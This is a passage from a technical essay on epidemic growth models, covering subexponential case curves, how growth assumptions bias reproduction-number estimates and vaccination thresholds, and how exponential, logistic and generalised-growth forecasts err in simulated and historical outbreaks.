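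The shape of the distribution also matters. If z instead follows another skewed distribution, the inverse Gaussian, with the same variance of 0.5, one case grows to 4.3 cases by rt = 2, compared with 4.0 for the gamma distribution. By rt = 10, the totals are 103 and 36, respectively. Yan and Chowell acknowledge that different combinations of baseline rate and risk distribution can produce the same curve, so they fix the baseline rate and choose a family of distributions in advance.

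### The cubic growth of AIDS in the United States

In the 1980s, cumulative AIDS cases in the United States grew as the cube of time. Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989), in *AIDS and a risk-based model*, fitted the national reports with

A(t) = 174.6(t − 1981.2)³ + 340

where t is the date in years. The formula matched the data to within 2% from mid-1982 to early 1987, while the doubling time rose from less than six months to more than two years. It gives about 1,740 cases in March 1983 and 5,050 a year later. A forecaster who expected cases to keep multiplying by the same factor every year would have predicted about 125,000 by March 1987. The formula gives 38,000.

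Colgate and colleagues explained the cubic growth by dividing people according to risk behaviour, such as the number of new sexual partners a year, and assuming that people mix mainly with others at similar risk. In a group with risk r, infections grow exponentially at a rate proportional to r, so the time needed to infect most of the group is proportional to 1/r. Most people in the small, highest-risk groups are infected first, followed by those in larger groups at lower risk. Because the infection spreads more slowly in each successive group, the total number of infections grows more slowly than exponentially.

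The cubic growth of AIDS cases can be derived by assuming that the number of people with risk r is proportional to r^(−3). By time t, the infection has filled every group with a risk above some level r*, which is proportional to 1/t. The number of people above r* is proportional to 1/r*², so infections grow as t². In data from San Francisco, almost nobody developed AIDS in the first two years after infection, and about 6% of the infected group did so in each later year. New AIDS cases are therefore roughly proportional to the number of people infected two years earlier, and cumulative AIDS cases grow as t³.

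The press had credited the slowdown to education about AIDS, an explanation that Colgate and colleagues thought encouraged complacency. Most people who developed AIDS in the early and mid-1980s had caught the virus before they could have known about it. Colgate and colleagues estimated that even people who developed AIDS in early 1988 had caught it, on average, in late 1983, about when safer sex was becoming common.

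This timing is strong evidence against behaviour change as the main cause. The evidence for the risk model is weaker. With homogeneous mixing, most early infections would have been among people at average risk, whereas the first patients were mostly at high risk, as the model predicts. But the r^(−3) distribution is based on small surveys of men at London clinics and on Kinsey's 1948 figures for sexual activity, which included masturbation. A distribution of r^(−4) would have made AIDS cases grow as t⁴.

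### Containment of COVID-19 in China

Between 21 January and 2 February 2020, confirmed COVID-19 cases in China outside Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, rose from 60 to 6,000. *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China* (Maier and Brockmann, 2020) reports that cumulative cases in the worst-affected provinces grew as a power of time, with exponents of about 2.1. Hubei followed a similar curve after an early exponential phase.

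They attributed this to containment. Lockdowns and fear of infection kept susceptible people at home, while hospitals and households isolated people with symptoms. Their model adds both effects to the SIR model. Susceptible people leave circulation at rate κ₀, and infectious people leave at rate κ₀ + κ as well as recovering at rate γ. With β as the transmission rate, the number of infectious people early on is approximately

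I(t) ≈ I(0) exp[(β − γ − κ − κ₀)t − βκ₀t²/2]

Isolating only infectious people changes κ, which slows growth but leaves it exponential. Removing susceptible people adds the term in t², which bends the curve on a logarithmic axis. The Hubei estimates in Maier and Brockmann's February 2020 preprint imply that κ₀ was about 0.07 per day, so half of the remaining susceptible people left circulation every nine or ten days. At that rate, the number of infections stops growing after about 16 days.

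Using only data from before 12 February, the model forecast the final count of laboratory-confirmed cases well, underestimating it by 4% in Hubei and by 7% in the rest of mainland China.

The fit is less convincing as evidence about the cause. Maier and Brockmann fixed the reproduction number for an uncontrolled outbreak at 6.2, and they report in their preprint that the model failed to reproduce the power laws when this number was below 6. They also tried a version in which hospitals and households isolate only infected people, so susceptible people run out because they catch the disease. This version could also produce the observed growth if only a small number of people were ever at risk. Maier and Brockmann say they cannot rule out other contributing factors.

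Travel is one such factor. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention* finds that daily new cases in nearly all provinces grew exponentially, at about 0.3 per day, in the first week after Wuhan's lockdown. It cites reports that most of this growth came from cases imported from Hubei. If so, the shape of the early curves elsewhere in China is poor evidence about local transmission.

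### Contact networks and linear case curves

By May 2020, cumulative cases in the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and several other countries had grown almost linearly for weeks. Growth stays linear only if the effective reproduction number stays close to 1. In *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear*, Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020) considered this too unlikely to happen by coincidence in so many countries. They noted that most European countries had enough tests by then, so a test shortage that capped the daily count was an unlikely explanation there.

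Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020) proposed that the structure of people's contacts caused the slower growth. They simulated an outbreak in a small-world network of 1,000 people, where each infected person stayed infectious for six days and had a 10% chance per day of infecting each contact. With an average of eight contacts, cases followed the usual S-shaped curve and 98% of people caught the disease. With three contacts, cases rose almost linearly until the outbreak ended with 17% infected, compared with about 77% in the matching SIR model. The growth pattern changed at a critical number of contacts between these values, which they estimated at 7.2 for COVID-19. They assumed five contacts per person in the United States and 2.5 in Austria under lockdown, and obtained curves close to the real ones without fitting any parameters.

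Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi (2021), in *Infection curves on small-world networks*, repeated the simulations and disagreed. They found that below the critical number, the reproduction number is below 1 and the outbreak dies out. Thurner and colleagues had identified linear growth by low variation in daily cases, but variation is also low when there are hardly any cases. Prolonged linear growth was possible only very close to the critical number.

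In *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi*, Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2021) agreed that linear growth requires a reproduction number near 1 and denied having claimed otherwise. They maintained that overlapping contacts raise the critical number of contacts above its value under homogeneous mixing. For their COVID-19 parameters, the critical number is 7.2, compared with 4.8 under homogeneous mixing. But their American simulation used five contacts, well below 7.2, which is hard to reconcile with the reply.

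The network model therefore explains why an outbreak might spread more slowly than the SIR model predicts, but not why the reproduction number would stay near 1 in many countries at once. It could stay there if people cut their contacts when cases rise and resume them when cases fall.

### Why the cause matters to a forecaster

Two outbreaks with different causes can have almost identical case curves. The next table compares two such outbreaks, both calculated using the equations of Chowell and colleagues (2016) with one initial case and R0 = 2. Transmission declines over time in one outbreak (q = 0.2 per generation), and mixing is non-random in the other (α = 0.86).

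| Generation | New cases, exponential growth | New cases, declining transmission | New cases, non-random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 42 | 47 |

A forecaster could not tell the two slower outbreaks apart after five generations. If nothing changes, this hardly matters, because they still have similar numbers of new cases after ten. But if people return to their old habits after the fifth generation, the outbreak with declining transmission starts doubling again and has 436 new cases in generation ten. The outbreak with non-random mixing still has 47, because its growth had not slowed through a change in habits.

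Slowing that comes from contact structure is more likely to last, but it isn't permanent. Holiday travel or a large funeral can add the long-distance links that a local wave lacks. Contact restrictions can also create clustering. *Inferring the effect of interventions on COVID-19 transmission networks*, a study of Germany in 2020, argues that people under restrictions mostly met a single close group, such as their household or work team. This clustering would fade when the restrictions ended.

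A forecaster who mistakes structural slowing for the effect of a control measure will expect too much from that measure elsewhere. Checking whether growth was already subexponential before the measure began can help avoid this mistake. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the 2014 Ebola epidemic began, Chowell and colleagues (2015) found subexponential growth before interventions started. Official control measures can't explain that slowing, although residents may have changed their behaviour on their own.

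Otherwise the forecaster needs data beyond the case curve. Chowell and colleagues (2016) recommend independent measurements of contact networks and of when and how strongly people changed their behaviour. *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026) found in simulations that stronger clustering required a higher risk of infection per contact to produce the same early reproduction number. If surveys show how many contacts people have and household studies show how risky each contact is, a forecaster can therefore reject levels of clustering that don't fit the observed growth.

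## How the growth assumption changes the estimated reproduction number

Health authorities also use early case counts to estimate how many people each case infects. Chowell and Viboud note that epidemiologists often estimate this number, R0, by fitting a model that assumes exponential growth. This method measures a growth rate and converts it to R0. If the growth rate was falling, the method gives a single estimate for a reproduction number that was changing.

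### From a growth rate to a reproduction number

The SIR formula and the fixed-interval formula given earlier convert the same growth rate into different reproduction numbers because they assume different spreads of generation intervals. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derived both formulas from an equation that demographers use for births.

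Let w(a) be the probability that a generation interval lasts a days. On average, each person infected a days ago causes Rw(a) new infections today. If I(t) is today's incidence, adding up the contributions from all earlier days gives

I(t) = R Σ w(a)I(t − a)

Under exponential growth at rate r, incidence a days ago was I(t)e^(−ra). Substituting this and dividing by I(t) gives

1/R = Σ w(a)e^(−ra)

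Suppose the growth rate r is 0.65 per day and every generation interval lasts exactly three days. Then the reproduction number R is e^1.95, or 7.03. If half the intervals last two days and half last four, the mean is still three days, but R is 5.77. The early transmissions speed up the outbreak by more than the late ones slow it down, so a lower R produces the same growth. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that, for a growing outbreak with a given growth rate and mean interval, R is highest when all intervals are the same length.

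Chowell and colleagues (2016) calculated R for three interval distributions, each with a mean of three days, using a growth rate of 0.65 per day. When time is continuous, the sum becomes an integral and gives these formulas, where T is the mean interval.

| Distribution of generation intervals | Formula for R | R |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in the SIR model | 1 + rT | 2.95 |
| Gamma, with a standard deviation of one day | (1 + rT/9)^9 | 5.84 |
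| Fixed | e^(rT) | 7.03 |

The choice of generation interval distribution matters less when an outbreak grows little within one generation. For influenza growing at 0.20 per day with a mean interval of 2.85 days, Wallinga and Lipsitch estimated R as 1.57 with exponential intervals, 1.77 with fixed intervals, and 1.73 with the intervals observed in Japanese households. As a rule of thumb, fixed intervals overestimate R by less than 5% if the standard deviation of the real intervals is below 46% of the doubling time. At a growth rate of 0.65 per day, cases double in just over a day, so the standard deviation would have to be less than about half a day to meet this condition.

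How epidemiologists collect intervals can also distort estimates of R. Contact tracers may start with a sick person and look back for the infector. While cases are rising, recently infected people outnumber those infected earlier, so tracers find too many short intervals. In the example with two-day and four-day intervals, 79% of those traced backwards would last two days. A forecaster who used that distribution would estimate R at 4.3 instead of 5.8. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish these backward intervals from the intrinsic ones used in models, and warn that using the wrong distribution can misguide control measures.

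The conversion also assumes homogeneous mixing. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that, in a population divided into groups, the conversion also depends on how the groups mix.

### The reproduction number under generalised growth

If every generation interval lasts exactly T days, R is simply today's incidence divided by incidence T days ago. Under exponential growth this ratio is always e^(rT). Under generalised growth, incidence is

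C'(t) = r[C(0)^(1−p) + (1 − p)rt]^(p/(1−p))

Chowell and colleagues divided incidence at time (g + 1)T by incidence at time gT, where g is the number of generations since the start. The r in front of the bracket cancels, which leaves

R_g = [1 + r(1 − p)T/(r(1 − p)gT + C(0)^(1−p))]^(p/(1−p))

The denominator grows with g, so the reproduction number falls towards 1 for any p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 1, the formula approaches e^(rT).

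In one example, p = 0.8, r = 0.65, T = 3 days and C(0) = 1. Then r(1 − p)T is 0.39 and the exponent is 4, so R_0 (the value for g = 0) is 1.39^4, or 3.73. For the next generation, the formula gives (1 + 0.39/1.39)^4, or 2.69. The table compares this outbreak with an exponential one that has the same r, T and C(0).

| Generation, g | Day | New cases a day, p = 0.8 | R_g, p = 0.8 | New cases a day, p = 1 | R, p = 1 |
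|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 3.73 | 0.65 | 7.03 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.69 | 4.6 | 7.03 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.21 | 32 | 7.03 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 1.94 | 226 | 7.03 |
| 4 | 12 | 28 | 1.76 | 1,586 | 7.03 |

R_g falls mostly in the early generations, to 1.36 by generation ten and 1.10 by generation forty. For large g, it is approximately 1 + p/[(1 − p)g], regardless of r and C(0).

### Comparing the models on the same cases

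The table makes the growth assumption look more important than it is, because it compares two curves that no forecaster could fit to the same case reports. The two outbreaks have the same r, but by day 12 one has 28 new cases a day and the other has 1,586.

Since the units of r depend on p, an r from a generalised-growth fit shouldn't be used in the exponential formula. *An investigation of spatial-temporal patterns and predictions of the coronavirus 2019 pandemic* fitted the generalised-growth model to the first month of COVID-19 in Colombia and obtained r = 1.40, p = 0.64 and a reproduction number of about 1.3. Treating 1.40 as an exponential rate per day, with a fixed generation interval of three days, would give a reproduction number of 67.

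A fair comparison fits both models to the same cases. Suppose the outbreak with p = 0.8 is the real one, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of its incidence on days 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The slope is 0.283 per day, which gives an R of 2.34. This is far below 7.03 and lies between the values for the first generation (3.73) and the latest (1.76).

The exponential estimate is therefore a rough average of the reproduction number's values over the outbreak so far. It overestimates current transmission by a third and underestimates initial transmission by more than a third. Chowell and colleagues state that methods based on exponential growth inflate the reproduction number when growth is subexponential. In this example, that is true of the current value but not of the initial one.

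The generalised-growth model doesn't give a reliable R0 either, because its estimate for the first generation depends on where the case series begins. If the same outbreak were first detected at five cases instead of one, the formula would give 2.71 instead of 3.73.

### The renewal equation and the two-step method

A forecaster can avoid assuming a constant growth rate by letting R vary and solving the first equation in this section for its value on each date:

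R(t) = I(t)/Σ w(a)I(t − a)

This is the renewal equation, which gives the instantaneous reproduction number. Wallinga and Lipsitch proposed it for outbreaks under control measures, where constant growth can no longer be assumed. If incidence grows exponentially, the equation reduces to their formula for 1/R. If all intervals have the same length, it gives the same ratio as R_g.

Once growth has slowed, the spread of the generation intervals has little effect on the estimated reproduction number. On day 15 of the outbreak with p = 0.8, the renewal equation gives a reproduction number of 1.76 with three-day intervals and 1.74 with an even mix of two-day and four-day intervals. Under exponential growth at r = 0.65, the values were 7.03 and 5.77. Chowell and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where they needed only the mean interval to estimate the reproduction number when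 p was small enough.

Early case counts are small and irregular, so a reproduction number calculated directly from them fluctuates. Chowell and colleagues therefore first fitted r and p by least squares to the first three to five generations of reports, with C(0) fixed at the first observation. They then applied the renewal equation to the smooth incidence curve from this fit, using a gamma distribution for the generation interval. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 200 simulated series with random (Poisson) variation around the fitted curve.

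The model determines the shape of the smooth estimate. Any fitted p between 0 and 1 will eventually make R fall towards 1. The declining reproduction numbers that Chowell and colleagues report across 21 outbreaks are therefore another way of expressing the fitted values of p, not independent evidence that transmission was falling. The 200 simulated series don't test this either, because they all come from the same model.

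Chowell and colleagues also restricted p to values between 0 and 1, a limit that Champredon and Earn call unnecessary and potentially misleading. The true value of p for an exponential outbreak is 1, so under this limit random error can only lower the estimate. The average estimate would therefore be below 1 even if every outbreak grew exponentially.

The first few estimates of R need particular caution. *Using Phenomenological Models to Characterize Transmissibility and Forecast Patterns and Final Burden* reports that R for Zika in Antioquia, Colombia, fell from about 10 to about 2 within 28 days. Those days cover only the first two generations of infection, and many of the infectors may have caught the disease before the series began. Because the series omits them, the denominator of the renewal equation is too small and R is too large, so part of such a fall can be artificial.

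### Smallpox in Khulna, 1972

Refugees began returning to newly independent Bangladesh in December 1971, some from camps in India where smallpox was spreading. The disease reached Khulna, the country's third-largest city, where health teams detected 1,073 cases before they contained it, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the global campaign.

Chowell and colleagues applied their two-step method to the first seven weeks of this outbreak, which peaked in week ten. With a mean generation interval of 14 days, they estimated a reproduction number of 1.97 (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.62). They contrasted this with Gani and Leach's 2001 range of 3.5 to 6.0, which they described as based on exponential growth.

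The gap matters for vaccination, because an outbreak can't grow once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R.

| Estimate | Reproduction number | Vaccination threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Khulna, lower limit | 1.61 | 38% |
| Khulna, central estimate | 1.97 | 49% |
| Khulna, upper limit | 2.62 | 62% |
| Older range, lower end | 3.5 | 71% |
| Older range, upper end | 6.0 | 83% |

The growth assumption does not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of estimates measure different things. The older range applies to unvaccinated people before any controls, according to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001), a news report on Gani and Leach's study. The Khulna estimate is an effective reproduction number in a population where many people were already immune. An effective number of 1.97 would result from an R0 of 3.5 if 44% of people in Khulna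 were immune, or from an R0 of 6.0 if 67% were.

Immunity at that level is plausible. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports surveys from 1970 in seven districts of what became Bangladesh, where 65% to 86% of people had vaccination scars. The level in Khulna may have been lower, since a scar doesn't guarantee immunity and the staff of the largest refugee camp had neglected vaccination. But prior immunity could explain the entire difference between 1.97 and the older range, with no change in the growth assumption.

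Estimates for another smallpox outbreak, in Abakaliki, Nigeria, in 1967, show how much prior immunity can matter. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) lists two estimates of R0 for it: 1.1 from a model that assumed random mixing and no prior immunity, and 6.9 from a model that allowed for existing immunity and uneven mixing. Gani and Leach had also criticised smallpox estimates of around 2 for neglecting immunity.

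The thresholds for Khulna agree when they are expressed as shares of the same population. The 49% is the share of still-susceptible people who would need vaccination. If R0 was 6.0 and 67% of the population was already immune, vaccinating 49% of the remaining 33% would raise total immunity to 83%, the threshold for an R0 of 6.0. A health officer who took 49% as the target for the whole population would have stopped far too early.

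Returning refugees may also have biased the Khulna estimate upwards. The renewal equation attributes every new case to an earlier case in the series, so people who arrive already infected raise the estimated R. To isolate the effect of the growth assumption, one would have to fit an exponential curve to the same seven weeks and convert its growth rate to R with the same generation intervals.

### Does subexponential growth lower the vaccination threshold?

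Chowell and colleagues suggest that the vaccination threshold may be considerably lower for subexponential epidemics, because the reproduction number falls towards 1 without intervention. They note that the 2014 Ebola epidemic ended after less than 1% of the population had become registered cases. Whether the threshold is lower depends on why the reproduction number fell.

When people reduce their contacts, transmission slows but the pathogen remains as infectious as before. In the behaviour model of Chowell and colleagues, with R0 = 2 and transmission declining at 0.2 per generation, the effective reproduction number is about 1.2 after eight generations. The formula 1 − 1/R then gives a vaccination threshold of only 17%, but the threshold under normal behaviour is still 50%. If health workers vaccinate 17% of people and everyone returns to their old habits, each case will infect 1.66 others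 on average and the outbreak will grow again. Nishiura and colleagues cite a smallpox model in which even gradual, moderate changes in behaviour drastically slowed the epidemic, so a low reproduction number during an outbreak may depend on precautions that people won't keep up.

The argument for a lower threshold is stronger if growth slowed because contacts overlap. On the square grid described earlier, where each case infects all its susceptible neighbours, the first case infects four people, so the formula gives a threshold of 75%. But percolation theory, the mathematics of how clusters connect, shows that vaccinating about 41% of people at random is enough to prevent unlimited spread, because the immune people break the grid into separate patches.

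Even so, the falling reproduction number doesn't give the correct threshold. In an unvaccinated population on the grid, the number falls from 4 to 2, 1.5 and 1.33 over the first four generations, so the formula gives thresholds of 75%, 50%, 33% and 25%. The last is well below the 41% needed. In the outbreak with p = 0.8, the calculated threshold likewise falls from 73% in the first generation to 43% in the fifth, even though the pathogen and the population may not have changed.

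A vaccination threshold is also most useful before an outbreak, when R has not yet declined. In Bangladesh's 2026 measles outbreak, weekly cases reached their highest recorded level, 10,427, after the emergency campaign had passed its official coverage target. *Nationwide Surveillance and Control Measures during Large Measles Outbreak, Bangladesh, 2026* concludes that health services must maintain herd protection continuously through routine and catch-up vaccination.

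Uneven contact can make a threshold too low as well as too high. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) describes smallpox outbreaks in India even where more than 80% of people had apparently been vaccinated. It suggests that R0, and therefore the threshold, may vary with the density of susceptible people. If so, a target based on an average reproduction number could leave the most crowded places unprotected.

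## How a wrong growth assumption biases forecasts of simulated epidemics

In a simulated epidemic, researchers know the true growth equation, so they can measure exactly how much a wrong growth assumption biases a forecast. Suppose an outbreak follows the generalised-growth equation with p = 0.96, r = 0.4 and one initial case. Cumulative cases are then (1 + 0.016t)^25, which is 217 on day 15 and 18,050 on day 30. On day 15, a forecaster who assumes exponential growth could choose the growth rate in several ways.

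| Choice of exponential rate | Rate per day | Forecast of cumulative cases on day 30 | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak's r, applied from day 0 | 0.400 | 162,800 | 9.0 |
| Average rate from day 0 to day 15 | 0.359 | 46,900 | 2.6 |
| Per-capita rate on day 15 | 0.323 | 27,350 | 1.5 |

A forecaster would probably reject the rate of 0.4, because it gives 403 cases on day 15 instead of 217. The average rate matches the counts on days 0 and 15 but still overshoots the day 30 count by a factor of 2.6. Even the day 15 rate is too high to forecast from, because the true per-capita rate keeps falling and reaches 0.27 by day 30.

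### Simulated outbreaks just below exponential growth

Chowell and Viboud tested the exponential assumption on outbreaks like this one. They simulated 500 outbreaks from the generalised-growth model with random (Poisson) variation, using r = 0.4, one initial case, five-day generations and values of p from 0.90 to 0.96. They then fitted an exponential curve and a generalised-growth curve to the incidence in the first three, four or five generations, with C(0) fixed at its true value of 1.

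The exponential fits underestimated the true r of 0.4, and the error grew as the fitting window lengthened. The same method, applied to the outbreak above without random variation, gives a rate of about 0.35 for three generations, 0.34 for four and 0.33 for five. Lower values of p increased the error. With p = 0.90 and four generations, the rate is about 0.29. The generalised-growth estimates centred on the true r and varied less as the window lengthened.

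For the forecasting test, Chowell and Viboud set p to 0.96, fitted both models to three generations, and used them to forecast the next three. The exponential forecasts soon rose well above the simulated outbreaks. Without random variation, the exponential fit predicts about 14,800 new cases on day 30, three times the true 4,900.

The design favours the generalised-growth model because that model generated the data. The test shows how inaccurate an exponential forecast is when growth follows this equation, but not how often real outbreaks grow this way.

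Fixing C(0) at 1 also adds to the exponential model's error. Estimating C(0) from the data lets the curve follow the most recent counts more closely. The growth rate then drops to 0.32 and the forecast for day 30 drops to about 8,500 new cases, less than twice the true number.

The simulated outbreaks also grew unusually fast, with each early case infecting about six others. Under generalised growth, the per-capita rate depends on how much cases have multiplied, and here they multiplied 217-fold in three generations. A slower outbreak with r = 0.1 and the same p has only 17 cases by day 30, and an exponential curve matched to days 0 and 15 gives 18. A small departure from exponential growth therefore matters within a few generations only if the outbreak is growing very fast.

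### Too slow at the start and too fast later

An exponential fit can underestimate the initial growth rate and still predict too many cases because the fitted rate, like the estimated reproduction number, is an average over the fitting window. In the example, the fitted rate of 0.355 is below the initial rate of 0.4 but above the rate of 0.323 on day 15.

The same thing happens when growth is exponential at first. Ma and colleagues simulated epidemics with the SEIR model, in which growth slows only because the number of susceptible people falls. They used a population of one million, an R0 of 2, a mean latent period of two days and a mean infectious period of five days, which gave a true initial growth rate of about 0.12 per day. They fitted exponential, logistic and Richards curves, and a delayed logistic curve for deaths that includes the time from infection to death.

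As the window lengthened, the exponential model's estimates diverged from the true initial growth rate sooner than the other models' estimates did. When the window ended at the peak, the exponential model underestimated the initial rate regardless of when the window began. For case data, estimates from the logistic and Richards models stayed close to the true rate for windows up to the peak, because these models have a parameter for the slowdown in growth. Grouping the daily counts by week made little difference.

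These simulations suit the logistic and Richards models, whose curves resemble SEIR epidemics. Ma and colleagues did not test the generalised-growth model, and they judged each model by how well it estimated the initial growth rate, not by its forecasts of later cases.

The size of the exponential model's error also depends on how the forecaster fits it. Ma compares fitting the curve directly to the counts with fitting a straight line to their logarithms. The direct fit gives more weight to later counts, where the deviations are largest. For the outbreak with p = 0.96, fitting a line to the logarithms of the first 15 days' incidence gives a growth rate of 0.344 and predicts 13,200 new cases on day 30. The direct fit with a free starting level gives a rate of 0.320 and predicts 8,500 cases. The logarithmic fit is better for estimating R0 because its rate is closer to the initial rate of 0.4,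 but its forecast is further from the true count of 4,900.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can allow for uncertainty in the growth rate if the rate's confidence interval is reliable. Coverage is the share of repeated simulations in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. Ma and colleagues measured coverage in 1,000 simulated epidemics. The exponential model's intervals were extremely narrow and often missed the true rate. More data made coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that was moving away from the true rate.

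When the simulated health service recorded every case, coverage was poor for all the models, even those whose estimates were centred on the true rate. The models were fitted as if the epidemic followed a smooth curve and all the scatter came from imperfect counting, but chance also affects transmission. If the first few cases happen to infect more people than expected, later incidence stays higher too. The counts may still lie close to a smooth curve, so the fit gives a precise estimate of the growth rate that differs from the true rate.

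Coverage improved when the health service recorded only 2% of cases. Random variation in which cases it recorded then outweighed random variation in transmission, so the method's assumption was nearly correct. With windows ending near the peak, coverage was close to 95% for the Richards model and about 90% for the logistic model. A forecaster with more complete surveillance data can therefore be more overconfident. In Ma's later test with 400 simulated epidemics and full reporting, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 43% of the time for the logistic model and 65% for the Richards model.

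Fitting models to cumulative counts lowered coverage much further. Ma and colleagues showed this using deaths in simulated epidemics where 2% of infected people died. When they fitted the models to daily deaths up to the peak, coverage was 88% for the Richards model and 84% for the delayed logistic model. Coverage was far lower for every model fitted to cumulative deaths. The fitting method treats each cumulative count as independent evidence, but ten extra deaths on day 20 raise every cumulative count from that day onwards, whereas they raise only one daily count.

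### Why early data say little about the final size

A model can estimate the initial growth rate well and still predict the final size poorly. *On epidemic modeling in real time* reports this for the 2009 influenza outbreak in Canada, where early fits of the Richards model gave fairly stable reproduction numbers but missed both the turning point and the final size.

In the logistic model, the final size K affects growth only through the ratio C/K, which is tiny at first, so a slightly higher r can make up for a much smaller K. The next table compares two logistic outbreaks that both start with ten cases.

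| | K = 5,000, r = 0.205 | K = 50,000, r = 0.200 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, days 1–5 | 18 | 17 |
| New cases, days 6–10 | 49 | 47 |
| New cases, days 11–15 | 131 | 126 |
| New cases, days 16–20 | 332 | 340 |
| Day of peak | 30 | 43 |
| Cumulative cases on day 40 | 4,400 | 18,700 |

In the first 20 days, the two outbreaks differ by at most eight cases out of about 340, and chance alone would typically shift that count by 18. So a forecaster on day 20 could not tell which outbreak was under way, although one will end up ten times larger than the other.

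Early estimates of K, the final size of the epidemic in the logistic model, can be too high or too low. If random variation in the case counts hides the slowdown, the best-fitting K can be enormous, because a logistic curve with a very large K is almost exponential at first. If growth is slowing for some reason other than an approaching limit, the estimate is too low, because in the logistic model the per-capita growth rate falls only as the epidemic approaches its final size.

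The size of this second error is easy to calculate. Suppose growth follows the generalised-growth equation and a forecaster fits a logistic curve that matches the current per-capita rate and how fast it is falling as cases accumulate. The logistic curve then has a final size of

K = C[1 + 1/(1 − p)]

With p = 0.96, the estimated final size K is 26 times the current number of cases. On day 15 of the first example, K is about 5,600, a total the outbreak passes on day 26. With p = 0.5, K is only three times the current number. The estimate rises in proportion to cases, so the end of the outbreak always seems near. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* reports that during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, logistic estimates of the final size for Sierra Leone and Guinea also kept increasing as new observations came in.

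Estimates of K, the final outbreak size, usually stabilize only after the turning point, when incidence peaks. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates for Zika in Brazil converged once the data extended slightly past it. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examined the second phase of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, which reached its turning point on 24 May. It estimated a final size of 223 cases from data up to 25 May and 271 from data up to 29 May. From 2 June onwards, the estimates stayed between 248 and 250. The turning point became detectable a week after it happened.

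A close fit to the cases so far doesn't make the estimated final size, K, reliable. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* fitted Richards curves closely to the 2020 case reports from two Brazilian states, but called the resulting final sizes highly unrealistic because nothing guaranteed that cases would keep following the curve.

*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* reports that noisy data determine K very precisely, which seems to contradict this, but its simulations start from curves fitted to outbreak series that include the peak and decline. The reported precision is also hard to believe. For the Richards model of mpox, the average error in K is about 0.002% with noise described as 20%, but independent errors of 20% in each weekly count should leave an error of a few per cent. The noise was probably much smaller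 than described.

Mechanistic models have a similar problem. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an SIR epidemic in ten million people with an R0 of 3 and fitted the model to noisy daily infections up to the peak. The fits estimated the growth rate, β − γ, well, but many pairs of β and γ have the same difference, so the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. In an SIR model, those values correspond to final sizes of 76% and 99% of the population.

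The noise in that simulation exceeded the daily count of infections for about the first 12 of 17 weeks. Melikechi and colleagues also derived a formula for shorter series. It implies that after 60 days, with noise they describe as 20% of new cases, a standard test has an even chance of failing to distinguish an R0 of 3 from one of 2.2 or 6.7. But their equation applies the 20% to everyone currently infected, which makes the noise about as large as the daily count. If the noise were 20% of new cases, the values would be 2.8 and 3.3. Even this narrower range assumes that the forecaster knows the initial number of infections and the share of infections that the health service detects, and few forecasters know either at the start of an outbreak.

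### Generalised growth near the peak

The generalised-growth model avoids the problem of estimating K by leaving it out, but the incidence it predicts never declines, so a forecast that extends past the peak will be too high.

Suppose an outbreak follows a logistic curve with r = 0.2 per day and K = 10,000, so that incidence peaks when cumulative cases reach 5,000. Two forecasters make predictions at three stages of the outbreak. One assumes that the current per-capita growth rate will continue. The other chooses r and p to match how that rate changed over the last doubling of cumulative cases.

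| Cumulative cases when the forecast is made | Actual new cases in next 14 days | Exponential forecast | Generalised-growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, about 15 days before the peak | 4,100 | 6,600 | 5,800 |
| 4,000, two days before the peak | 5,200 | 17,500 | 10,300 |
| 8,000, after the peak | 1,900 | 6,000 | 4,500 |

Both forecasts are always too high, but the generalised-growth forecast is closer. Its advantage is small at 500 cases, where p is 0.96 and growth still looks exponential. At 4,000 cases, p has fallen to 0.58, which lowers the forecast but can't make incidence decline. After the peak, the model's closest option is p = 0, which holds incidence at 320 cases a day while true incidence falls towards zero.

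This outbreak is logistic, so a logistic forecast would be exact. In the outbreak with p = 0.96, a generalised-growth forecast would be exact and a logistic forecast would be far too low. An exponential forecast is too high in both outbreaks.

Forecasters can partly avoid the overshoot by changing models near the peak. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, used generalised growth before the peak and the generalised Richards model near and after it. Their estimates of p also fell as they added more days of the rising phase. A falling estimate of p can therefore be a sign that the peak is approaching, though it could also mean that the equation never described the outbreak well. To change models in time during an outbreak, a forecaster would have to recognise that the peak was near.

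### Predicting whether a peak will come

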